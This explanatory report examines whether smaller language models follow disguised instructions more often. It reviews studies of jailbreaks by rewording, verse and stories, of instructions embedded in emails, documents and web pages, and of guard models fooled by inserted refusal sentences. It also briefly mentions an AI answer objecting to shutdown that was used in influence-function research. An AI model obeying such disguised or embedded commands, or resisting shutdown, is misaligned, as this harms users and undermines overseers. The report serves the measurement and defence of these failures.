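# Why smaller language models may abstract less and follow disguised instructions more: explanations and how to test them

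## The claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that answer email or search the web run on them. Developers train these models to follow instructions, but also to refuse some of them. People sometimes get around that training with a disguised instruction, one whose wording or position hides what it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that such attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request.

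Smaller models have a reputation for falling for disguises more often. A common explanation is that a small model has learned which words to refuse, so that new words with the same meaning get past it. That explanation bundles three claims:

1. The abstraction claim: smaller models respond less to what a text means and more to its particular words and format.
2. The behaviour claim: smaller models follow disguised instructions more often.
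3. The causal claim: smaller models follow disguised instructions more often *because* they abstract less.

The abstraction claim, the behaviour claim and the causal claim each need their own evidence. The behaviour claim is in dispute, since several studies have found larger models easier to mislead. Proving both the abstraction claim and the behaviour claim would still not prove the causal claim, because smaller and larger models differ in many other ways.

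### Inside a language model

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about the inner workings of models, explain that each layer takes its input from this list and adds its result back to it. The running list is called the residual stream. Activations are all the numbers the model computes along the way, both in the residual stream and inside the layers. The model uses the final state of the stream to compute a probability for every possible next token.

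Parameters, most of which are called weights, are numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. They stay fixed after training, while activations change with every text. Researchers who want to know how a model treats two wordings of the same request therefore look at its activations as well as its answers. They can train a simple classifier on the activations (a linear probe), or replace activations from one run with those from another and see whether the answer changes (activation patching).

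Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which continues text of almost any kind. Post-training then teaches it to behave as an assistant. Developers show it good answers, and reward some of its own answers while penalising others. Refusal, or declining a request, comes mainly from post-training. A base model may therefore be very good at understanding what a request means but have no tendency to refuse it.

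### What counts as small

No agreed line separates small models from large ones. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) cites earlier work that put the upper limit for small models at about 5, 9 or 30 billion parameters, and proposes a class of "tiny" models below roughly 3 billion. The 3-billion cutoff is based on hardware, since at the usual 16 bits per number the weights of a model that size take up 6 to 7 gigabytes, and many phones and consumer graphics cards have 8 gigabytes of memory. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, puts the limit for small models at about 20 billion, because models below that size suit high-end laptops and workstations.

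The line between small and large models also moves with time. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in November 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026) and would now count as tiny. Models of about that size are still very widely used. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks openly available models, counted 206.8 million downloads of a single 2-billion-parameter model by May 2026.

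"Size" can also mean several things. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. The total count indicates how much memory the model needs, and the active count indicates how much computation it does per token. *AlienBench* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 552 billion parameters in total, with 8 billion active on input and 16 billion on output. Its active count is comparable to the size of models that run on a laptop. Depth, meaning the number of layers, and the amount of training data also vary separately from these counts.

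The differences are easy to see in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, because the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the figures for eight models trained on the same corpus of about 36 trillion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Layers | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | all | 28 | distillation |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | all | 28 | distillation |
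| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | all | 36 | distillation |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | all | 36 | distillation |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | all | 40 | distillation |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 48 | distillation |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | all | 64 | four stages |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 94 | four stages |

The two smallest models have the same depth, although one has nearly three times the parameters of the other. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B are close in total size, yet the first has three quarters of the layers and uses about a tenth as many parameters on each token. Comparing models within this family at least holds the pretraining corpus constant, unlike comparing a small Qwen model with a large model from another company. *AlienBench* notes that providers of proprietary models do not disclose parameter counts, so anyone who ranks those models by size is guessing.

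The last column of the table matters most for the causal claim, because the Qwen3 models that differ in size also differ in how they learned to behave. Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher".

### Two kinds of disguise

Suppose a bookshop instructs its chat assistant never to reveal how a detective novel ends. One customer asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. Another asks which house guest the host should leave off next year's invitation list. This is a reworded request, meaning one that the model should refuse but that is put in an indirect, fictional or figurative form. To refuse it, the assistant has to recognise that this customer is also asking who the murderer is.

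Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise an email about the staff picnic, and one line in the email tells the reader to reply to everyone that lunch is at noon. A good summary mentions that line. An assistant that sends the reply has followed an embedded instruction, which is a command inside material it was only supposed to process. The assistant should have obeyed the same command if the office worker had typed it, so its mistake was about who may give it orders.

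Developers try to settle that question with tags. A model receives everything as one stream of tokens, so the tags mark which parts come from the operator, the user or an outside tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the tags also rank these sources. Operators outrank users, and the model should treat text from a tool, such as a web page it has fetched, as information and not as commands. A text's source role is its status as either an authorised instruction or data. A model can resist the line in the picnic email because it registers the email as data, or because the line resembles attacks from its training. The first defence works against any kind of command, including new-looking ones that the second would miss.

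The two disguises therefore test different abilities. Knowing who may give orders doesn't help an assistant in the bookshop, where the customer is entitled to ask questions. The command in the picnic email is plain and harmless, so skill at interpreting figures of speech doesn't help there. A study that combines both kinds into one score can show that small models do worse, but not which ability they are worse at.

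For either kind, the basic measurement is the share of disguised instructions that a model carries out. This report calls it the "following rate", and papers on attacks call it the attack success rate. A model that does not follow an instruction has not necessarily refused it, so *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorted answers into three groups: refusals, answers that did what the request asked, and unclear cases, in which the model may have failed to understand.

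### Abstraction and surface cues

Abstraction means responding to the meaning that differently worded texts share, rather than to their words or format. Its opposite is reliance on surface cues, which are features of wording, style, format or position that can change while the meaning stays the same. If the bookshop assistant refuses only when the word "murderer" appears, it relies on a surface cue.

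*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) puts the contrast into symbols. Let x be a user's input. Write z(x) for the meaning that matters to the task, such as the user's underlying aim, and n(x) for whatever depends on presentation, such as wording and framing. If two inputs x and x′ have the same meaning, so that z(x) = z(x′), then the model should give each possible answer y about the same probability in both cases:

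p(y | x) ≈ p(y | x′)

z(x) and n(x) are tools for thinking about the problem and can't be observed directly. The formula alone is too easy to satisfy, because an assistant that refuses every question treats all wordings alike. So the definition must also require different behaviour where the meaning differs. For example, the assistant should answer a customer who asks how crime writers usually hide a murderer, even though that question shares several words with the forbidden one.

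Models make both kinds of mistake. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested frontier models on requests written in several forms. In other forms, models gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests that they handled safely in the standard form, and refused some harmless requests that they answered in the standard form. The two effects were similar in size, though the harmful and harmless requests were not matched item by item. The study also found that indirect phrasing sometimes softens a request into an abstract question. In that case z(x) has changed, and answering is not a mistake. Anyone building a test of abstraction therefore has to check that the rewordings preserve the meaning.

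Abstraction is also not a single quantity. A model can be nearly unaffected by phrasing and still depend on the language, so calling it "more abstract" means little without saying which cue it has stopped depending on. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) shows this in guard models, which screen what other AI systems are about to do. Rewording instructions in English changed no general-purpose guard's verdicts by more than 1.4 percentage points beyond its own placebo rate. Two purpose-built guards changed somewhat more, by 3.5 and 1.8 points, and translation into other languages changed their verdicts two to three times as much as rewording did. Every guard whose verdicts changed at all changed more under translation than under rewording.

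It is hard to tell from ordinary answers whether a model is abstracting, because in ordinary text the familiar wording usually also has the right meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models without giving sample sentences, and chose rules for which the correct output went against common patterns in training data. They ran four models, one of them in two modes, and collected 50 outputs for each rule. The outputs shifted in the direction the instructions called for, much further in some models than in others. This is good evidence that language models can abstract, but it doesn't settle whether smaller models abstract less, because the researchers did not choose their models for a controlled comparison of sizes. They also see a range from concrete to abstract rather than a sharp line between surface patterns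 and meaning.

The evidence for a trend with size goes back to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). Their method estimates how a model's output would change if a given text were added to its training data, which identifies the training texts that matter most for a given answer. They applied it to an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of tokens with the answer but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it; one concerned Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the answer but had a similar theme, such as a story about a man close to death in a desert. This difference fits the abstraction claim well. But the calculations covered only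 pretrained models, so they don't show how either model would refuse requests after refusal training.

### Why the causal claim could be false

An older explanation of failed refusals, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, does not depend on a difference in abstraction between small and large models. Pretraining covers far more text, of far more kinds, than safety training, the part of post-training that teaches refusal. A model therefore has many abilities that its safety training did not cover. When an input relies on one of these abilities and falls outside what safety training covered, the model responds as though no rule applied. Wei and colleagues distinguish this from competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the training to follow instructions conflict with the training to refuse.

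Suppose the bookshop assistant learned Welsh in pretraining but saw only English examples of questions to refuse. When someone asks in Welsh who the murderer is, the assistant names the culprit. It could not have answered without abstracting across the two languages, but its refusal stayed tied to English. This assistant would score high on a general test of abstraction, and the test would not reveal the problem, because the abstraction extends to working out an answer but not to whether the model should give it.

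Mismatched generalisation can also lead larger models to follow disguised requests more often than smaller ones, because a disguise works only if the model can decipher it, and weaker models sometimes cannot. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and the larger GPT-4 32 harmful requests in an encoded form. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 3%, while 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were unclear. With a popular role-play disguise, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied more often, at 97% compared with 75% for GPT-4. A model that is worse at seeing through wording can therefore follow disguised requests more or less often, depending on how hard the disguise is to decipher.

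Mismatched generalisation is still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly because they had no access to the models' weights or training data. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) described the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the idea as overfitting, in which safety training uses relatively little data and the model learns the patterns in that data too closely.

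The causal claim looks weaker still for embedded instructions. The line in the picnic email is data rather than an order because of its position and the tag around it, which are both matters of format. A model that ignored format and responded only to a command's meaning would treat the command the same way in an email as in a message from the user, which is the error at issue. Ye and colleagues found that models tend to infer the source of a text from its style, even when the tag indicates a different source. To correct this, models would have to rely less on style and more on the tag, and it is far from obvious that greater abstraction in general would make them do so.

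The models also differ in their post-training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the two flagship models went through four stages, the last of which rewarded good behaviour on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and matching users' preferences. The six lighter models were instead trained on the flagships' outputs, which took a tenth of the computing time. This may have passed on the flagships' refusals intact, or only for the kinds of prompt used in that training. If Qwen3-0.6B abstracted less than Qwen3-32B and followed more disguised instructions, its size could explain the first difference and its post-training the second. The causal claim would then be false even though both observations were correct.

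One test is to give the small model the same post-training as the large one and measure again. If it now follows disguised instructions only as often as the large model does, but its abstraction scores have not changed, then low abstraction was not what made it follow them.

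## Checking whether smaller models follow disguised instructions more often

The evidence does not support the general claim that smaller models follow disguised instructions more often. When researchers tested several sizes from one model family, the larger models often followed more disguised instructions than the smaller ones. Some results do support the claim, but most of them compare models from different makers or use tasks other than following instructions.

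Comparisons within a family deserve the most weight, because models from different developers can differ in almost everything besides size.

### Reworded requests

Two surveys from 2025 appear to support the claim that smaller models follow disguised instructions more often. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 63 models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 70 harmful questions, both plainly and with seven kinds of attack, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. Almost half of the models (47.6%) gave harmful answers more than 40% of the time on average.

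That average is weak evidence about disguises. More than a third of the models (38.1%) answered over half of the questions when asked plainly, so for them a disguise was often unnecessary. Five of the seven attacks also keep the question's wording and add a computer-generated string that usually looks like gibberish.

The other two attacks hide the question in ordinary language. In one, a language model rewords the question using persuasion techniques. The other places the unchanged question inside text that people wrote to get around refusals. The survey includes 15 series of models with at least two sizes, counting successive generations such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 separately. The largest model complied with the reworded questions more often than the smallest in 12 series, less often in two and equally often in one. With the human-written disguises, the largest model's rate was higher in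 13 series and just over one point lower in the other two. For plain questions, it was higher in eight series, lower in six and the same in one, so a greater tendency to answer harmful questions of any kind can't explain the whole increase.

Even within a single family, the choice of attack can change whether the larger or smaller model follows disguised instructions more often. Google's Gemma 7B followed 15.7% of the human-written disguises, and Gemma 2B only 1.1%. But averaged over all the attacks and the plain questions, Gemma 7B had a lower rate than Gemma 2B (27.2% compared with 35.2%), mainly because it resisted the gibberish strings better.

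Differences between families were larger than any of these trends. Gemma 2B and SmolLM 1.7B are close in size, but SmolLM followed 71.7% of the human-written disguises, about 70 points more than Gemma. That gap is more than twice the largest change between the smallest and largest models of any one series. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore give almost any result.

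The second survey, *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), concludes more directly that security tends to degrade as models get smaller. It compared 13 models below 4 billion parameters with three models of 7 to 8 billion, using five kinds of attack. Its figures give an average following rate of about 31% for the small models and 25% for the larger ones. But all three larger models belong to the Llama family, while the small ones come from several developers and include some heavily compressed designs. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest rate of all 16, at 7.4%.

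Both surveys tested the Qwen2.5 family, in which larger models tended to follow disguised instructions more often, contrary to the claim. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model followed.

| Model | Plain (Wang and colleagues) | Human-written disguise (Wang and colleagues) | Plain (Yi and colleagues) | Average of five attacks (Yi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.9 | 14.9 | 7.9 | 34.3 |
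| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.6 | 17.7 | 1.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.3 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.7 | 40.6 | not tested | not tested |

The two teams used different questions, attacks and judges, so their agreement on the direction is some evidence for it. In the figures from Yi and colleagues, larger models were also better at refusing plain requests. Even the largest of the three, with 3 billion parameters, followed half of the disguised requests while refusing nearly every plain one, as one would expect from a model whose refusals depend on wording.

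Some of the low rates among small models come from meaningless answers rather than refusals. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, followed 63.8% of plain requests but only 8.9% of requests disguised so that a model has to decode them visually. Yi and colleagues read the answers of TinyLlama and two similar models and often found meaningless phrases unrelated to the request, which the judge had counted as harmless. Wei and colleagues had seen the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers to encoded requests were mostly unclear.

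### Poems and tales

The opposite claim, that smaller models resist better, became well known through *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025). Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems that expressed harmful requests through metaphor and gave them to 25 models, which followed 62% of the poems on average. The researchers reported that smaller models refused more consistently than larger ones from the same provider. In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, for example, GPT-5 nano followed 0% of the poems, GPT-5 mini 5% and the full GPT-5 10%.

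Each of those steps is one poem out of 20. If GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano both had a 5% chance of following any given poem, the number they followed would still differ by two or more about a quarter of the time.

In a much better test from the same study, the team had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, then tested every model on both the plain and verse versions. A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), hid harmful requests in 40 short stories and asked 26 models to analyse the plot. The table shows the percentage of requests that models followed, for four model families that appear in both studies.

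| Model | 1,200 prompts, plain | 1,200 prompts, verse | 20 poems | 40 tales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 1.47 | 0 | 38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.16 | 3.73 | 5 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 6.14 | 10 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.88 | 23.26 | 65 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 8.94 | 50 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27 | 0.60 | 10 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.06 | 9.69 | 45 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.01 | 5.45 | 35 | 47 |
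| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.67 | 64.77 | 75 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.79 | 65.79 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.15 | 66.73 | 100 | 86 |

On the larger set, as on the smaller one, the smaller GPT-5 models followed fewer requests. From smallest to largest, the three models followed roughly 18, 45 and 74 of the 1,200 verse prompts, and chance is unlikely to explain differences that large. But OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the only ones in the table whose names give their size, show the opposite order, with the smaller model following more requests in every column. The three Gemini models differed widely on the 20 poems but were within two points of each other on the 1,200 prompts.

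A model's provider predicted its vulnerability better than its size did, as Bisconti and colleagues noted. Provider averages on the verse prompts ranged from 5.24% for Anthropic to 72.04% for DeepSeek, while the largest gap within any family in the table is about 14 points.

The tales did not produce a size trend either. Large models followed the disguised instructions in 71.8% of tales, medium ones in 72.3% and small ones in 66.4%, which Bisconti and colleagues described as no substantial effect. The GPT-5 models, which had resisted nearly all the poems, followed the instructions in more than a third of the tales. A model's result on one disguise therefore does not reliably predict its result on another, and a size trend found with poems may not hold for stories.

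### Embedded instructions

The clearest size trend concerns embedded instructions, and it contradicts the claim that smaller models follow disguised instructions more often. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built from the kind of leftover notes found in ordinary documents. For example, a user might ask for a translation of a draft in which an editor has left a note about shortening the second paragraph. The model should translate the note along with the rest of the draft.

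Each test case combines one of 13 tasks, such as translating or extracting names, with three distracting instructions drawn from a pool of more than 40. For each case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a text of about 500 Chinese characters with the distractors worked in as casual remarks. It also wrote a correct answer and five yes-or-no scoring questions, one on whether the model did the task, three on whether it ignored each distractor, and one on whether the format was right. The researchers checked all the questions by hand and corrected the roughly 2% that had problems. They presented the cases in three arrangements, with the task in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the operator's standing instructions.

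A model passes a case only if it meets all five criteria. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 65.97% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter one. The decline appeared in all three arrangements.

A model can fail a case by following a distractor or by getting the task or the format wrong. Every pass means that the model ignored all three distractors, so the smallest model followed a distractor in at most 34% of cases. The largest model failed 62.4% of cases. The claim that smaller models follow disguised instructions more often could still be true here, but only if the largest model got the task itself wrong in a large part of those failures, despite having almost 400 times as many parameters as the smallest.

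The strict scoring makes the gap look bigger than it would for a single distractor. If all failures came from distractors, and a model ignored each one independently with probability r, the pass rate would be r³. That gives r ≈ 0.87 for the smallest model and r ≈ 0.72 for the largest, so they would have followed about 13% and 28% of individual distractors, respectively.

The distractors are harmless, so a model that follows one has made a mistake about source role without breaking any safety rule. The trend also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the largest and smallest Qwen3 models had different post-training.

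#### The likelihood analysis

Su and colleagues also looked for the trend in the probabilities that the models assign to answers. They took 131 cases in which the largest Qwen3 model had failed badly and measured how probable six smaller Qwen3 models found two fixed answers to each: the correct one and the largest model's distracted one. Their measure was perplexity, which for an answer of N tokens x₁ to x_N is

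PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | all earlier text))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean that it assigned the tokens lower probabilities on average. The researchers' robustness margin ratio is the perplexity of the distracted answer divided by that of the correct answer. A high ratio means that the model assigns a much lower probability per token to the distracted answer than to the correct one.

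| Model | Correct answer | Distracted answer | Ratio | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 | 1.80 |

Su and colleagues conclude that scaling weakens the boundary between correct and distracted behaviour. The ratio does fall as models grow beyond 1.7 billion parameters, but there could be other reasons for this. Qwen3-235B wrote the distracted answers and Gemini wrote the correct ones, so larger Qwen models may just be better at predicting Qwen3-235B's style, whatever the answer contains. To rule this out, one could have Qwen3-235B write both sets of answers, or take both from an unrelated model.

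The ratio also tends to shrink as a model gets better at predicting text in general. Perplexity can't go below 1, so as both perplexities approach 1, their ratio does too, even if how the model handles distractors doesn't change.

The ratio is a poor guide to what a model will write. All six models assigned the correct answer a lower perplexity than the distracted one. If both answers were 200 tokens long, the 8-billion-parameter model's ratio of 1.45 would make the correct one about 10³² times as probable. Yet that model failed 46% of cases when the task and text came in one message. The last column of the table helps to explain this, because the models' own answers had perplexities below 2, so both fixed answers were far from anything the models would normally write. The drop in pass rates is solid evidence about behaviour, and the likelihood analysis adds little to it.

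#### Manipulative websites

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested web-browsing agents on sites with "dark patterns", designs that steer visitors towards choices they did not intend to make. Some of these are embedded instructions, such as a pop-up urging the visitor to buy a particular air fryer. Others, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping, contain no instruction, so the results are only partly relevant to whether smaller models follow disguised instructions more often.

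The team compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that can read images. The share of attempts in which the dark pattern worked rose from 38.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model to 73.7% with the 72-billion-parameter model. The share in which the agent reached the user's goal also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%.

The second trend weakens the first as evidence, because an agent that gets lost on the home page never reaches the checkout page with the pre-ticked box. The smallest model reached the goal, fell for the trick, or did both in at most 50.2% of attempts, and did neither in the rest. Among the attempts that ended in at least one of those outcomes, the trick worked in at least 77% (38.5 divided by 50.2). The same calculation for the largest model gives at least 74%. The published figures are therefore compatible with the trick working no more often on larger models in attempts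 where the agent got far enough to reach either outcome.

Results for other models suggest the same thing. The dark patterns worked on Nemotron Nano 12B and UI-TARS 7B in only 23.3% of attempts each, but these agents failed 70% and 65% of their tasks. Cuvin and colleagues ran a control without the dark patterns, in which six commercial agents completed nearly every task and never took the unwanted action. Running that control on each size of Qwen2.5-VL would show how much of the trend is due to competence.

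#### Why rates from different tests can't be combined

Comparing a small model's rate from one paper with a large model's rate from another can mislead, because the same model's rate can vary widely between sets of tasks. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on several sets of tasks in which an outside source, such as a Slack message, contains a command. The unmodified model followed the command in 84.4% of the 96 runs in one set, but in only 34.6% and 31.2% of the runs in two other sets of 240 runs each. That gap of more than 50 points is larger than the whole trend across model sizes on DistractionIF.

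### Guard models

The best evidence for the claim comes from guard models, which judge whether a text is harmful instead of answering it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence of refusal into harmful answers written by other models, leaving the harmful content in place. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

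Three of the tested families include a smaller guard with about 1 billion parameters and a larger one with about 8 billion. Averaged over two datasets and three positions in the answer, the smaller guard was fooled more often in every family, by 6.27, 7.46 and 7.00 percentage points. The larger guard was fooled more often in only two of the 18 individual comparisons.

The researchers also ran a control that most of the other studies lack, inserting neutral sentences, such as a fact about geography, to see whether any added text would change the verdict. On one dataset, refusals at the start of an answer fooled the 1-billion-parameter version of the guard GuardReasoner in 21.71% of cases, and neutral sentences fooled it in 4.98%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, trained on the same dataset, the figures were 15.96% and 5.67%. The smaller guard was thus more sensitive to refusals in particular.

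This result clearly shows that smaller models can rely more on a surface cue. But a guard that misjudges an answer has not followed an instruction, so the result supports the claim that smaller models abstract less better than the claim that they follow disguised instructions more. Training also mattered at least as much as size. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, misjudged 37.72% of the same cases, far more than the small GuardReasoner. None of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data were labelled "harmful", which encouraged it to treat refusals as safe.

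### Checks that a size comparison needs

A single following rate mixes several things that can change with size. Four checks help to separate them.

A test of disguised requests also needs the same requests stated plainly. Otherwise, a model that refuses nothing could be mistaken for one that is easily fooled by disguises. The 1,200 verse prompts are more informative than the 20 poems in large part because they have plain counterparts. For embedded instructions, the equivalent controls are giving the command openly as the user, to see whether the model can carry it out, and running the task with the command removed.

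**Harmless text in the same disguise** helps show whether a model refused a harmful request or failed to understand it. A small model might follow 10% of harmful poems and a large one 40%, which makes the small model seem safer. But if the small model can sensibly answer only 15% of equally difficult harmless poems, such as one that asks in metaphors how to bake a layer cake, and the large one can answer 95%, then the small model followed about two thirds of the harmful poems it understood (10 out of 15) and the large one well under half (40 out of 95). The small model seemed safer mostly because it didn't understand the poems. Bisconti and colleagues raise incomprehension as a possible explanation for their own results, but their scores cover only harmful requests. Harmless text also exposes a model that refuses anything in verse. Such a model follows few harmful poems, but it is reacting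 to a surface cue.

A model may understand a request and still be unable to carry it out, as the web agents showed. Researchers should record refusals, failed attempts and irrelevant answers separately, and report how often models of each size complete the same task when nothing interferes.

**Judge error.** Most studies use a language model to score the answers, and it may make different mistakes for models of different sizes. Yi and colleagues found that simple matching rules counted irrelevant answers as successes, which greatly overstated the success of attacks on small models. They switched to a guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B. But Feng and colleagues later fooled this guard, among others, with inserted refusals, and Wang and colleagues observed some small models refusing a request and then complying anyway. Such a guard could miss those answers.

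Even modest errors by the judge can create a false size trend. Suppose that a small and a large model both follow 20% of disguised requests, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from each. It also wrongly flags 10% of the small model's harmless answers, because they ramble, but only 2% of the large model's. The measured rates would be 26% for the small model and 19.6% for the large one. People should check a sample of answers from every size, as Su and colleagues did with 200 answers for each of the models they audited, and report the judge's error rates by size.

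### Percentage points or log-odds

Even with perfect data, analysts can reasonably disagree about which model a disguise affects more. Suppose a small model follows 10% of requests when they are plain and 40% when they are disguised, while a large model follows 2% and 20%. The small model's rate rises by 30 percentage points and the large model's by 18, so the disguise seems to affect the small model more.

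Many statistical models instead measure change in log-odds. For a rate p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.

| | Plain | Disguised | Rise in points | Odds multiply by | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 40% | 30 | 6 | 1.79 |
| Large model | 2% | 20% | 18 | 12.25 | 2.51 |

On this scale, the disguise affects the large model more. Both answers are valid. Percentage points count the extra harmful answers per hundred requests, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to release a model. Log-odds suit questions about mechanism if we think of a disguise as shifting a tendency to refuse, because the same shift changes a 2% rate by fewer percentage points than a 10% rate.

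The same reversal occurs in real data. When requests were put into verse, the rate at which gpt-oss-20b followed them rose by 19.38 percentage points, and the rate for gpt-oss-120b rose by 8.12. In log-odds, the larger model had the larger rise, 2.47 compared with 2.02. The smaller model follows more requests with or without the verse, whichever scale is used. But whether the verse weakened its refusals more than the larger model's depends on the scale, and so does any argument that it relies more on familiar wording.

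By contrast, the full GPT-5's rate rose more than GPT-5 nano's on both scales: by 5.05 percentage points compared with 0.65 (subject to rounding), and by 1.77 in log-odds compared with 0.59. A conclusion that holds on both scales is much safer. Researchers should publish all four rates and choose a scale before they see the results. They also need enough prompts to keep the rates away from zero, where log-odds are undefined. GPT-5 nano's score of zero on the 20 poems, for example, can't be converted to log-odds without an adjustment.

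## Measuring abstraction and how it changes with size

The rate at which a model follows disguised instructions can't show whether it abstracts, because a model may refuse an instruction without understanding it, or understand it and follow it anyway. Researchers have therefore tried to measure abstraction more directly by estimating which training texts shaped an answer, testing whether a rule learned with one set of symbols carries over to another, and counting the internal features shared by differently worded texts. The best-known results from each method suggest that larger models abstract more. Later comparisons are mixed, and several suggest that abstraction depends on training as well as size.

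### Tracing an answer to its training texts

Retraining a large model with an extra copy of each training text would be far too expensive, so Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how each text affects an answer. The calculation has four steps:

1. They computed how the log-probability of the answer would change if each parameter changed slightly. This list of slopes is called a gradient.
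2. They computed another gradient, for the model's prediction error on one training text. It indicates which way training on that text would push the parameters.
3. They adjusted for curvature, meaning how strongly the model's predictions for its other training texts react when the parameters move in a given direction. One extra text can move the parameters far only where those predictions hardly react.
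4. They combined the results into a score, and repeated this for at least 10 million training passages to find the highest-scoring ones.

For a passage z and an answer with log-probability f, the score is

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the prediction error, G for the curvature, I for the identity matrix, and λ for a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula has a minus sign because training lowers L. A score of 1 means one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7.

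They examined many answers besides the one about being shut down, using models of four sizes. For each of five other answers, the table describes a highly influential passage in the smallest and largest models.

| Answer | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a trade between being helpful and being harmless | A comment on parody that also uses the phrase "a race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design goals for AI agents |
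| The solution to a sum about selling clips | A legal text about clips on a lift | A worked calculation of how many friends people have |
| Code for a search, with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | Code for the same kind of search in another programming language |
| A comic false account of Canada's prime minister | A post about a rock band that the answer mentions | Satire about Brexit |
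| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | An economics text that names the index | An economics text that names the index |

In the first four rows, the small model's passage shares words with the answer, while the large model's passage shares the answer's subject or style. The last row is an exception because, for simple facts, models of every size tended to draw on texts that contain the fact. A study limited to factual questions could therefore miss the trend.

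The trend also appeared across languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two answers, then translated the answers and their prompts into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated versions in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing that order brought the influence close to zero, so a model can depend less on particular words and still depend on their order.

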